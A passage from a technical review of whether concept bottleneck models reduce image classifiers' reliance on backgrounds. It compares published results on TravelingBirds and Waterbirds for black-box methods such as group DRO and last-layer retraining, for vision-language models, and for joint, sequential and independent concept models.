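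Even with independent training, incorrect concept predictions lead to the wrong species. A concept predictor that uses both the bird and the scene may predict the wings of a cuckoo and the beak of a species that appeared in coffee shops in the training images. No species in the table has that combination, but the label predictor still outputs one.

### What the argument requires of the concepts

Koh and colleagues call TravelingBirds a toy experiment. They expect concepts to help when artefacts of the training data are more strongly correlated with the label than with the concepts. They warn that an arbitrary set of concepts will not necessarily make a model more robust, and that the result depends on the kind of shift. For instance, a bottleneck on plumage colours would help little if the model were trained on adult birds and tested on young birds with different plumage.

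The first condition, then, is that the concepts be less tied to the background than the label is. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, give a formal version for models that represent concepts as directions in the vector space of a model such as CLIP. Let $c$ be the direction of a concept, and let $z_1, \dots, z_k$ be the directions of confounders, meaning properties such as "indoor" that accompany a class in the training data. For a linear predictor fitted by least squares, they show that

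$$\lVert \text{bias} \rVert^2 \propto \sum_{i=1}^{k} \langle c, z_i \rangle^2.$$

The bias disappears only if the concept is orthogonal to every confounder. In an experiment with cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors, researchers removed environment-related concepts by hand and checked the rest for overlap with "indoor" and "outdoor". The average overlap was fairly small but not zero, at 0.80 compared with 1.65 between the concepts themselves.

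This mechanism differs from the sharing argument because CLIP's directions are fixed before anyone fits the label predictor, so a misleading training set cannot move the "hooked beak" direction toward the "water" direction. But if hooked beaks mostly appeared near the sea in the photographs CLIP learned from, the two directions may overlap from the start.

A second condition is that no concept names the background. The CUB attributes meet it because they all describe birds, but a list from a language model may not. If the list includes "beach", the label predictor can use the background even when every concept score is correct. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tested this on Waterbirds with two kinds of concept model. Retraining them with bird concepts alone raised worst-group performance by 6 to 13 percentage points, while retraining with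 background concepts alone lowered it by 8 to 12 points.

Deleting the background concepts from a finished model did not work as well. In one of the models, setting their weights to zero raised accuracy by 40 points for landbirds on water, but lowered it for waterbirds by 23 points on land and 53 points on water. The label predictor had presumably relied heavily on water to identify waterbirds, and the remaining weights could not make up for the loss. A user who finds "beach" in the list therefore has to remove the concept and refit the label predictor.

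Third, the concepts must be sufficient to determine the label. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar prove that, in their linear setting, part of a concept model's error depends on how much of the correct predictor the concepts cannot express. A small set of concepts helps when training examples are scarce, but this part of the error matters more as the number of examples grows. CUB's class-level concepts meet the condition, since each species has a unique vector of them. The condition holds much less well for the original per-image annotations, which record what annotators saw in each photograph. The best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained on these annotations identified only 37.5% of test birds correctly.

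Insufficient concepts lower accuracy and, in joint training, can also lead the model to rely on the background. The label loss rewards the concept predictor for adding whatever information the named concepts lack, and the background readily supplies it when each scene is paired with one species. A developer may then take high species accuracy as a sign that the concepts are sufficient, although the missing information came from the background.

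The last condition is that the label predictor receive only information about the concepts. A concept score can predict its concept well and still carry other information. For example, all black-winged species might score above 0.9 on "black wing", with the exact value depending on the scene. Together, 112 scores could easily encode which of 200 scenes is in the picture. Koh and colleagues connected the label predictors of their sequential and joint bird models to the raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, so these predictors could use such differences. Concept embedding models pass on a vector for each concept, which can carry even more additional information.

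Rounding each concept score to "present" or "absent" removes the information in the decimals, but a network can still recognise the scene, infer the species from it and give the right yes-or-no answers for that species. Saralajew and colleagues note that a vector of hard class-level concepts can still identify the species. The amount of extra information in real concept scores has to be measured, and audits on CUB have found a good deal.

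### A result about the amount of data

Koh and colleagues also prove a result that favours concept bottlenecks, but it concerns how much data a model needs. They consider linear regression with $d$ input features and $k$ concepts. The concepts are linear functions of the input plus noise of variance $\sigma_C^2$, and the target is a linear function of the concepts plus noise of variance $\sigma_Y^2$. A model's excess error is the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples grows,

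$$\frac{\text{excess error of the independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of the standard model}} \;\le\; 1 - \rho\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)$$

in the limit, where $\rho$ is the target's share of the two noise variances added together. With 10 concepts, 100 input features and four times as much noise in the target as in the concepts, $\rho$ is 0.8 and the bound is 0.28. The bottleneck then has at most 28% of the standard model's excess error. It gains because it learns most of the mapping from the concepts, which are less noisy than the target, and has only a few weights left to learn from the target itself.

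A similar benefit appeared in practice on knee X-rays, where the sequential bottleneck graded arthritis roughly as well with about a quarter of the data as the standard model did with all of it. But on CUB, the sequential and independent bottlenecks were less accurate than the standard model at every amount of data that Koh and colleagues tried.

None of this applies to background shift. In the proof, the training and test examples come from the same distribution, and the input features are independent of one another, so no feature can be correlated with another the way water is with seabirds. Both excess errors also shrink to zero as the training set grows, but reliance on the background may not shrink at all, because the background-only rule would fit a larger TravelingBirds training set just as perfectly if species and scenes were paired in the same way.

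### What the theory of reasoning shortcuts adds

A separate line of theory, from neuro-symbolic AI, concerns when a model that predicts the right labels must also have learned the right concepts. In these systems, a neural network extracts concepts and logical rules derive the label from them. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use the term reasoning shortcut for a model that gets the labels right with the wrong concepts. Their example is a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that confuses the two still stops every time, so no number of correctly labelled scenes will reveal the mistake. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency.

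Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, extend the theory to concept bottleneck models, which learn the label predictor as well. Let $\alpha$ map the true concepts to the predicted ones, let $\beta$ map the predicted concepts to a label, and let $\beta^*$ be the correct rule. The authors count the pairs that fit the training data,

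$$\beta(\alpha(c)) = \beta^*(c) \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in training},$$

and subtract the pairs that are correct up to renaming the concepts or their values. Their main theorem says that if none are left over, every model that fits the training distribution as well as possible has learned the intended concepts and the intended rule. It assumes that the image determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that the label predictor never gains confidence by hedging between concepts that imply different labels.

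Often many pairs remain. For the task of deciding whether the sum of two handwritten digits from 0 to 4 is odd, there are 64 shortcuts if the developer supplies the rule and about 100,000 if the model must learn it. Bortolotti and colleagues also found that models trained on the full range of digits tended to merge digits into fewer concepts than the task defines. They attribute this to simplicity bias, which could also lead a bird classifier to favour either a dark wing or a familiar scene.

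The theorem covers models trained without concept labels, but Koh and colleagues supplied them. Bortolotti and colleagues note that full concept labels provably rule out a wrong mapping from true to predicted concepts. This would prevent a model from confusing pedestrians with red lights, but not from relying on the background in TravelingBirds, because the guarantees that Marconato and colleagues set out apply only to inputs that can occur in training. Only 200 of the 40,000 combinations of species and scene can occur in training. On those 200, a detector for black wings and one that checks the scene against a list give identical answers, so neither is wrong under the theory.

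All four combinations of class and background occur in Waterbirds, so with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the best-fitting concept model would classify the rare groups correctly. The best-fitting black-box model would too, because the bird determines the label. Any advantage of concepts must again come from how networks learn from limited data.

Correct concepts do not guarantee a correct label predictor either. In another digit experiment, Bortolotti and colleagues removed every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one from the training data. A rule that subtracts one digit's parity from the other's fits the remaining pairs but fails on the missing ones. Every version of their bottleneck model scored at least 0.97 out of 1 on familiar pairs. On the missing pairs, the model scored 0.01 without concept labels and 0.40 with them. It reached 0.97 only when the researchers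 also trained the label predictor on true concepts.

Independent training supplies both kinds of supervision, which is a reason to prefer it when the test set contains new combinations of concepts. In TravelingBirds, a species has the same true attributes in training and test, so new combinations arise only when the concept predictor makes a mistake.

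## Controlled experiments on black-box classifiers

Judging whether concepts reduce a classifier's reliance on the background requires knowing how much a black-box classifier relies on it. Researchers have measured this many times on Waterbirds, but for a single network architecture, published worst-group accuracies range from 6.7% to 92.9%, depending on how they trained the network and whether they used group labels.

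### Standard training

In the first experiments on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, pretrained on ImageNet. They gave it standard training for 300 epochs, or passes through the training set. By then it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

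They also tried two ways to keep the network from fitting its training images so closely. A much stronger weight penalty, a term in the loss that grows with the size of the network's weights, lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.3%. Stopping after one epoch lowered it to 6.7%. Average accuracy hardly changed, at 95.7% and 93.8%.

The one-epoch network behaved much like the background-only classifier, which would score 95.0% on average and 0% on its worst group. The network averaged 93.8%, so even if it got every landbird right, it must have recognised more than three quarters of the waterbirds on water. If waterbirds on land were its worst group, as is usual on Waterbirds, it recognised fewer than 7% of them.

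A network that cannot fit every image fails on the exceptions first, because they add little to the average loss. Even on the training images, worst-group accuracy was 35.7% with the strong penalty and 7.1% after one epoch. With longer training, the exceptions are nearly all that is left to improve. The network can fit them by learning to recognise the birds or by memorising details of individual images. It probably did some of both, since it classified all of the training exceptions correctly but a much smaller share of those in the test set.

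Later papers report different worst-group accuracies for a ResNet-50 with standard training. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, got 74.9%. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, quote 69.1% from an earlier comparison of methods, and Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, report 80.1%. None of these networks used group labels in training. A concept model with a worst-group accuracy of 75% would beat two of these black-box baselines and fall below the third, so its score means little unless the same researchers also trained a black-box model under the same settings.

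### Group DRO and upweighting

Group DRO replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\ell$ for the loss on one image. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws some images, raises the weights of groups with a high loss, and then updates the network in proportion to these weights. It needs a group label for every training image.

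Group DRO helped much less when Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence with ordinary settings. Once a network fits every training image, its loss is close to zero in all four groups, so the highest group loss, which group DRO minimises, is also close to zero. This is true even if the network has memorised the exceptions instead of learning to recognise birds. Worst-group accuracy was 76.9% on Waterbirds, and on the celebrity faces group DRO did no better than standard training, at 41.1%.

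The settings that hurt standard training made group DRO work. It reached 84.6% with the strong weight penalty and 86.0% after a single epoch. Both settings prevent the network from fitting every training example, and group DRO keeps the resulting errors from concentrating in the rare groups.

The gap between training and test accuracy was still 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a tuned constant. This term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land, so training focuses more on the smaller group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

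In the final comparison, every method was tuned for worst-group accuracy on the balanced validation set. Group DRO reached 91.4%, upweighting (equal sampling from each group) 88.0% and standard training 63.7%. Group DRO and upweighting used group labels in both training and validation, while standard training used them only in validation. Group DRO's lead over upweighting is about twice its standard error, so it is less certain than either method's lead over standard training. Giving the rare groups more weight alone accounts for most of group DRO's improvement over standard training.

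### Retraining only the last layer

A low worst-group accuracy might mean that a network never learned what the birds look like. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that it usually has learned this, but that its last layer gives too much weight to the background. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), tests the idea directly:

1. Train a network on the full training set in the standard way, without group labels.
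2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest, which turns each image into a list of numbers called features.
3. Take a balanced set of images, with equally many from each group. On Waterbirds, this is 133 validation images per group.
4. Fit a new linear layer to the features of these images by logistic regression, with a penalty that drives the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced sets and average the weights.

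With DFR, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above group DRO, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. DFR uses group labels only for the validation images, both to fit the last layer and to tune the penalty. A linear layer can only combine existing features, so the frozen layers must have carried enough information to recognise most of the birds.

A second experiment reached the same conclusion without refitting anything. Kirichenko and colleagues made versions of Waterbirds with correlations of 50%, 95% and 100% between bird type and background, trained a ResNet-50 on each, and tested all three networks on birds against plain grey. With the usual scenes behind the birds, worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4%, respectively. On grey it was about 94% for all three, so even the network trained without any exceptions to the correlation could recognise the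 birds once the scene was removed.

The researchers also found that a network's score for a class is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the scene alone. This explains how a network can recognise a gull in a forest and still output "landbird", because the forest contributes more to the total.

However, not all of the loss in accuracy comes from the training correlation. A network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds could not have learned which scenes go with which birds, yet its worst-group accuracy fell from 95.5% on grey backgrounds to 75.2% with scenes, evidently because unfamiliar scenery itself hurts recognition.

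All of these networks started from ImageNet weights, so they may have learned some of their bird features before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on pictures with an easy digit in the top half and something harder in the bottom half. When the easy digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks relied on it alone and scored 0% on their worst group. A new linear layer could still recover the label from the bottom half with high accuracy if that half contained a digit or an item of clothing. If it contained a photograph of a car or truck, the new layer did well only when the easy digit did not match the label in some of the training pictures. A network can therefore fail to learn the harder feature if the shortcut is perfect and far simpler.

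#### Challenges to this reading

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) examines which parts of an image activate individual features before and after retraining. It concludes that DFR can improve worst-group accuracy, but the resulting classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations. This is plausible because a single feature may respond partly to the bird and partly to the scene, and a linear layer can only reweight that feature as a whole.

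To study why last-layer retraining works, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1 in both the training and retraining sets, keeping the number of images constant. Retraining the last layer helped only when the retraining images were better balanced than the training images, and it hurt when they were worse balanced. Earlier papers had reported gains even when the two sets were equally unbalanced, which suggested that retraining helped in itself. A network trained from the start with a given balance did about as well as one whose last layer was retrained with that balance.

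These results show that the improvement comes from the exceptions among the retraining images, so DFR is of little use on TravelingBirds unless someone supplies images of birds on other backgrounds. They do not contradict the claim that the features exist, which Hill and colleagues also accept.

Park and colleagues derive a formula that separates a network's features from the weights of its last layer. Let $w$ be those weights, let $\Delta_{\text{scene}}$ be the average difference in features between backgrounds within a class, and let $\Delta_{\text{bird}}$ be the average difference between classes on the same background. In the usual case, where the minority groups do worst, the worst-group error is

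$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{cor}(w, \Delta_{\text{scene}})\,\lVert\Delta_{\text{scene}}\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{cor}(w, \Delta_{\text{bird}})\,\lVert\Delta_{\text{bird}}\rVert\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the lengths take the covariance of the features into account. DFR changes only $w$. Another option is to change the features so that $\Delta_{\text{scene}}$ shrinks. Park and colleagues add penalties that do both while the network trains, and report a worst-group accuracy of 91.2%. Their method needs group labels in training to calculate the differences.

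### Different species in the rare group

Group DRO and DFR both learn from a small number of exceptions, so their results might not carry over to other species. Jo and colleagues re-split Waterbirds so that the training images of waterbirds on land show only waterfowl, such as mallards, and the test images of waterbirds on land show only seabirds, such as gulls. All the methods they compared on this version use group labels.

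DFR's worst-group accuracy fell only from 90.2% to 89.2%, but PDE's fell from 90.3% to 84.4% and LISA's from 89.2% to 79.1%. Group DRO seemed to improve, from 90.6% to 91.7%. Jo and colleagues traced the apparent gain to landbirds mislabeled as waterbirds in Waterbirds, which lower scores on the original test. With corrected labels, group DRO scored 94.1% on the original split, so the change of species lowered its accuracy by about two points.

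Their own method extends group DRO by training on the worst small change to each image's features as well as on the worst group. The permitted change is larger for smaller groups, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$. The method scored 93.7% after the change of species. At least on Waterbirds, the best black-box methods seem to have learned more than the appearance of the few species they saw on the wrong background.

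### Choosing the training images

Zhang and colleagues changed the training images instead of the training method. They used a separate network to break each image into visual patterns, such as a wing colour or a type of foliage, and then picked images one at a time, favouring those with patterns that were still rare in the chosen set. The selection used no group labels. They used the patterns only to choose images, and the classifier trained on those images was an ordinary ResNet-50.

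When they selected 10% of the training set, 18.8% of the chosen images (roughly 90) were exceptions, compared with 4.0% (roughly 19) in a random selection of the same size. Worst-group accuracy was 68.6% with their selection and 52.3% with the random one.

To find out how much of this was due to the extra exceptions, Zhang and colleagues drew images at random, with the same number from each group as in their own selection. This gave 63.7%, so the number of exceptions explains about 70% of the improvement. It also explains nearly all of the improvement in a stricter test, which counts a bird only if the network classifies it correctly on four different backgrounds. On this test, ordinary random selection scored 57.6%, random selection with matched groups 84.2%, and their method 86.5%.

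The result also depends on which exceptions are in the training set. With the same group sizes, training on a selection of difficult images gave 52.2%, while training on easy ones gave 64.0%. None of Zhang and colleagues' selections beat the full training set, which has all 240 exceptions and gave 80.1%. Their method is therefore more useful for studying what causes background reliance than for reducing it when all the images are available.

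### Vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP can classify birds without any training on Waterbirds. The developer writes a phrase for each class, and the model picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the image's. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested CLIP and a newer model, SigLIP 2, this way and found worst-group accuracies of 51.3% and 50.9%, respectively, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Any reliance on the background must come from the images and captions the models were originally trained on, rather than from the correlation in the Waterbirds training set.

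Accuracy varies widely with the choice of model and phrases. On one version of Waterbirds, *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) reports overall accuracies of 82.5% for a small CLIP model and 93.8% for a SigLIP model, both with phrases based on species names. Zaazou and Thomas got averages of only 74.5% and 72.4%. Overall accuracy can be high even when accuracy on one group is low, so the higher figures do not show that these models ignore the background.

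A developer can also tell a model that answers questions in words which meaning of the label is intended. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* prompts Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which reasons before answering, to say whether a picture shows a landbird or a waterbird and to ignore the background.

Training on Waterbirds can help or harm a vision-language model, depending on how strongly the background correlates with the bird type. Zaazou and Thomas used standard training to fit a linear layer to the frozen image features of CLIP and SigLIP 2. At a 95% correlation, worst-group accuracy rose to 61.6% for CLIP and 67.4% for SigLIP 2. At 100%, it fell to 24.5% and 21.9%, well below the results without training. Updating the whole model gave similar figures at 100%, so much larger pretraining did not protect these models from a perfect correlation. With DFR, which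 needs balanced images, the models reached 91.3% and 92.2% on the 95% version.

#### Training the features to ignore the background

Zaazou and Thomas noticed that the vector for a composite picture is close to the sum of the vectors for the object and the scene. The match was closer in CLIP and SigLIP 2 than in networks trained without text. If a developer pastes one bird onto many random scenes and averages the vectors, the differences between the scenes mostly cancel out, leaving a vector for the bird plus a constant that is the same for every bird.

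They use this average as a target. In a second stage, they paste the bird onto new random scenes and train the model to output the target vector for each picture. They then fit a linear layer on Waterbirds in the standard way. Worst-group accuracy was 92.1% for CLIP and 93.2% for SigLIP 2 at a 95% correlation, and 91.8% and 92.7% at 100%. The method needs masks of the birds but no group labels.

The 100% version contains no exceptions, but the model had already seen equivalent pictures in its extra training. That training paired birds from CUB with random scenes from Places, the same two sources as Waterbirds, so some pictures showed waterbirds on land. To test the effect of this, Zaazou and Thomas trained a control model on the same composites to predict the class directly. At a 100% correlation, it reached 71.4% for CLIP and 76.8% for SigLIP 2. Seeing birds on random backgrounds thus accounts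 for 70–80% of the improvement, and matching the target vectors accounts for the rest.

The masks don't have to be numerous or exact. With only 50 birds, each on at least 16 backgrounds, accuracy stayed within about 3 points of the full result. Replacing the masks with plain boxes around the birds lowered CLIP's worst-group accuracy to 82.5%, still far above the 24.5% without the extra training. *Automated Background Swapping* likewise uses just 287 hand-labelled masks to train a detector that separates the birds from their backgrounds.

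### Comparing concept models with these results

The table lists the main results on the original test and the group or background information each method used. The correlation is 95% unless stated otherwise.

| Model and training | Group labels or other supervision | Average | Worst group | Source and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard, one epoch | None in training | 93.8% | 6.7% | Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 |
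| ResNet-50, standard, 300 epochs | None in training | 97.3% | 60.0% | Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 |
| ResNet-50, standard, tuned | Group labels in validation | 97.0% | 63.7% | Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 |
| ResNet-50, upweighting, tuned | Group labels in training and validation | 95.1% | 88.0% | Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 |
| ResNet-50, group DRO, tuned | Group labels in training and validation | 93.5% | 91.4% | Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 |
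| ResNet-50, standard | None | 98.1% | 74.9% | Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022 |
| ResNet-50, DFR | Group labels in validation, also used to fit the last layer | 94.2% | 92.9% | Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022 |
| Group DRO with altered features | Group labels in training and validation | 92.6% | 90.8% | Jo and colleagues, 2025 |
| ResNet-50, penalties on features | Group labels in training | 92.1% | 91.2% | Park and colleagues, 2025 |
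| ResNet-50, standard | None in training | Not given | 80.1% | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 |
| SigLIP 2, no training on Waterbirds | None | 72.4% | 50.9% | Zaazou and Thomas, 2026 |
| SigLIP 2, linear layer | None in training | 83.6% | 67.4% | Zaazou and Thomas, 2026 |
| SigLIP 2, linear layer, 100% correlation | None | 63.2% | 21.9% | Zaazou and Thomas, 2026 |
| SigLIP 2, background-invariant features | Bird masks, no group labels | 95.3% | 93.2% | Zaazou and Thomas, 2026 |
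| SigLIP 2, background-invariant features, 100% correlation | Bird masks, no group labels | 95.6% | 92.7% | Zaazou and Thomas, 2026 |

The averages are not all comparable. Sagawa, Kirichenko, Jo and their colleagues weight the groups by their shares of the training set. Zaazou and Thomas evidently do not, because with that weighting a model that relied heavily on the background would have a high average even at a 100% correlation.

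A concept model trained without group labels should be compared with a black-box model also trained without them. It would be unreasonable to expect the concept model to match group DRO, which uses group labels, and misleading to credit concepts with an advantage over a network trained for only one epoch. But concept labels are extra supervision too. Like masks, they describe the bird and leave out the scene, so a comparison with standard training alone cannot show whether concept labels are a better use of annotators' time than a few hundred masks.

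## Controlled experiments on models trained with human-annotated concepts

On TravelingBirds, Koh and colleagues compared their black-box classifier with the independent, sequential and joint bottleneck models. All four started from the same pretrained Inception-v3 network. The table shows each model's error rate on the shuffled test and on ordinary CUB photographs.

| Model | Species errors, ordinary CUB | Species errors, TravelingBirds | Concept errors, ordinary CUB | Concept errors, TravelingBirds |
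|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box (standard) | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The black-box model had the lowest error on ordinary CUB and the highest on TravelingBirds. Its error rose by 45 points, compared with 24 to 28 points for the bottleneck models. On TravelingBirds, its error was 13 to 15 points higher than theirs. Random variation in training cannot explain this gap, because two standard deviations across seeds came to less than 2 points for every model. The seeds do not measure variation from how scenes are paired with species, because the released dataset has only one random assignment. With 200 species, another assignment would probably give similar averages, though a few pairings could still shift them slightly.

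Part of each increase in error may come from the pasting itself, so comparing models on TravelingBirds is more reliable, and the concept-based models did better there. But the bottleneck models still got about half of the birds wrong, roughly twice as many as on ordinary photographs (somewhat more than twice for the joint model). Unless pasting caused most of that increase, their concept predictors still relied considerably on the background.

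### How eight wrong concepts lead to the wrong species

A concept error of 3.4% means about 4 wrong concepts per image out of 112, and 7.2% means about 8. Such small numbers of mistakes would not make the predicted species wrong half the time if they were scattered at random. Suppose that two similar species differ in only four concepts, and that the label predictor gives these equal weight. It can confuse the species only if at least two of the four are wrong. With independent mistakes at a rate of 7.2%, this would happen in about 3% of images. Even a species with five such look-alikes would be misclassified less than 15% of the time.

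Mistakes in predicting concepts cluster in some images. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that a concept bottleneck model got 96.4% of individual concepts right on ordinary CUB, and all 112 right in 36% of images. If mistakes were independent, fewer than 2% of images would have had none. The paper's own model showed the same pattern on TravelingBirds, with 94.5% of individual concepts right and all of them right in 41.6% of images.

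Clustered errors are unsurprising because many CUB concepts encode the same property. If a model mistakes a black bird for a brown one, it gets both "black" and "brown" wrong for the wing, and probably for the back, tail and crown too, which would make eight wrong concepts from a single error.

An average of eight wrong concepts can therefore come from a mix of images with few or none and images with many. If the 52% of birds classified correctly had no wrong concepts and the other 48% had about 17 each, the average would be eight. This exaggerates the split, since some correctly classified birds also have wrong concepts. But the same calculation for the independent model on ordinary CUB gives about 16 wrong concepts per misclassified bird. The new backgrounds thus seem to have increased the number of birds that the concept predictor got badly wrong, rather than adding a few mistakes to every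 bird.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

The source of the errors is clearest in the independent model, because its label predictor learned only from the true attributes. The new backgrounds can therefore harm its species predictions only by making the concept scores wrong or uncertain.

The sequential model could also learn from traces of the training scenes in its concept scores, but its error was only 1.4 points higher, slightly more than the variation between seeds would produce. The joint model had more opportunity to use these traces, yet it had the same error as the independent model. If leakage had caused most of the failures, the joint model should have done clearly worse.

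Leakage may still have played a part. The joint model's error rate was 4 points lower than the independent model's on ordinary photographs, but this advantage disappeared on TravelingBirds. The advantage may have come partly from information in the scores that stopped being useful when the backgrounds changed. Or joint training may have produced both better bird detectors and more leakage, and their effects cancelled out. Rounding the joint model's scores to "present" or "absent" on the shuffled test would help distinguish these explanations, but the published comparison includes only unrounded scores.

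Robustness also depends on $\lambda$, the weight on the concept loss. The benefit must disappear somewhere between the joint model's $\lambda = 0.01$ and the standard model's $\lambda = 0$, but Koh and colleagues tested only one joint model on TravelingBirds. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how much robustness a developer would lose by lowering $\lambda$ to gain accuracy on ordinary photographs.

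### The missing multitask control

Koh and colleagues also trained a multitask model on ordinary CUB. It predicted the species directly from the network's last-layer features, while an additional loss encouraged those features to predict the same concept labels. Its error of 16.2% was the lowest of all their bird models. They left it out of the later experiments because correcting one of its concepts does not change its species prediction. That is sensible in a paper about interventions, but it means they did not test this model's robustness.

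The table shows that a narrow layer alone does not make a model robust. The standard model also has a layer of 112 units, and the joint model differs from it only in the added concept loss. It remains unknown whether the species prediction has to pass through the concepts for a model to be robust, or whether training on concept labels is enough.

A multitask model with an error near 48% on TravelingBirds would suggest that the concept labels are enough for robustness. Developers could then have it without losing accuracy on ordinary photographs. An error near 63% would mean that the bottleneck is essential. There is some reason to expect the second result, because a multitask model could learn good bird features and still classify by the scene, like the black-box networks that Kirichenko and colleagues studied. It could predict the concepts from its bird features and the species from its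 scene features, since the scene predicts the species perfectly in training.

The best indirect evidence for the opposite view comes from *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*. Its model learns how well an image fits a species, how well the image fits a set of concepts, and how well the concepts fit the species. It classifies a bird by searching for the concepts and species that fit best overall. Information can thus go straight from the image to the species, as in a multitask model. On TravelingBirds, the model classified 58.4% of birds correctly, compared with 51.8% for the best bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues.

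On ordinary CUB, most of this model's accuracy seems to come from the direct route. A version with only that route scored 82.5%, one that had to go through the concepts scored 72.6%, and the full model scored 81.2%. If the same is true on TravelingBirds, concept labels can help without a strict bottleneck, but the paper doesn't report this breakdown there. It also uses a ResNet-101, a larger network than Inception-v3, and copies the bottleneck results from Koh and colleagues instead of retraining those models. Some or all of the 6.6-point difference could therefore come from the larger network.

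### Concept embeddings on TravelingBirds

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained several concept models on TravelingBirds. Unlike Koh and colleagues, they tested the models both on images that kept the training link between species and background and on images that did not. They also made a harder version of the dataset with only a random quarter of the concepts, to test the models when the concepts are insufficient to identify the species.

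Their own model, MixCEM, tries to limit what a concept embedding can carry when an image is unfamiliar. Each concept $i$ has two vectors that are the same for every image, $\bar{c}_i^{+}$ for "present" and $\bar{c}_i^{-}$ for "absent". The network adds a correction $r_i^{\pm}(x)$ that depends on the image:

$$c_i^{\pm} = \bar{c}_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x).$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the predicted probability of the concept and $H$ is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the prediction is certain and 1 when it is fifty-fifty. The correction is smaller when the prediction is uncertain, so the model then relies more on the shared vectors.

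With a quarter of the concepts, MixCEM was more accurate than the other models in the main comparison, both with and without the background link. On the test without the link, after the researchers corrected every available concept, MixCEM was over 10 points more accurate than IntCEM, a concept embedding model trained to respond well to corrections. With all the concepts and no corrections, however, ProbCBM, which also uses shared vectors, was the most accurate model on that test. ProbCBM had been much less accurate on ordinary CUB, at 68.2% compared with 76.5% for MixCEM and 76.7% for a standard concept embedding model.

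Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that shared vectors help because they block information that is not about the concepts. This fits the reversal in ranking and is compatible with the small effect of leakage in the original experiment, where each concept had a single score instead of a vector. They also suggest that shared vectors help a model represent training examples that lack the background link. That cannot be the reason here if they used the original training set, which has no such examples.

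MixCEM's use of uncertainty may also be poorly suited to this dataset. The test scenes come from the same categories as the training scenes but appear behind different birds. A concept predictor that relies on the scene could therefore be confident and wrong, and MixCEM keeps its image-specific correction when the predictor is confident.

### Coloured backgrounds and coop-CBM

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, tested a simpler shift. They cut the birds out of the CUB images and put them on plain coloured backgrounds, with a random colour assigned to each species. Birds appeared on their species' colour with a probability of 80% in training and in one test set, and 30% in a second test set.

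Their own model, coop-CBM, adds a second label predictor during training, which predicts the species directly from the image features. Another part of the network predicts the concepts from the same features, and the final species prediction uses only these concepts. The extra label loss is meant to make the features more useful for the task while keeping the bottleneck. An optional loss pulls together the features of images that share a concept and separates those of images that do not.

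On the second test, the black-box model scored 27.7%, the independent bottleneck 30.9%, the joint bottleneck 32.9% and coop-CBM 35.4%, or 36.2% with the optional loss. Every concept model beat the black-box model, which had been the most accurate on the first test. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou conclude that concept models learn features that are more robust to background changes. Joint training again did at least as well as independent training, which is further evidence that leakage was not the main problem.

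The differences are small compared with the spread of 2 to 3 points in each result, and the 3-point lead of the independent bottleneck over the black-box model is especially uncertain. A classifier that used only the colour would score about 80% on the first test and 30% on the second. The models scored 81–87% and 28–36%, so all of them, including the best concept model, seem to have relied mainly on the colour.

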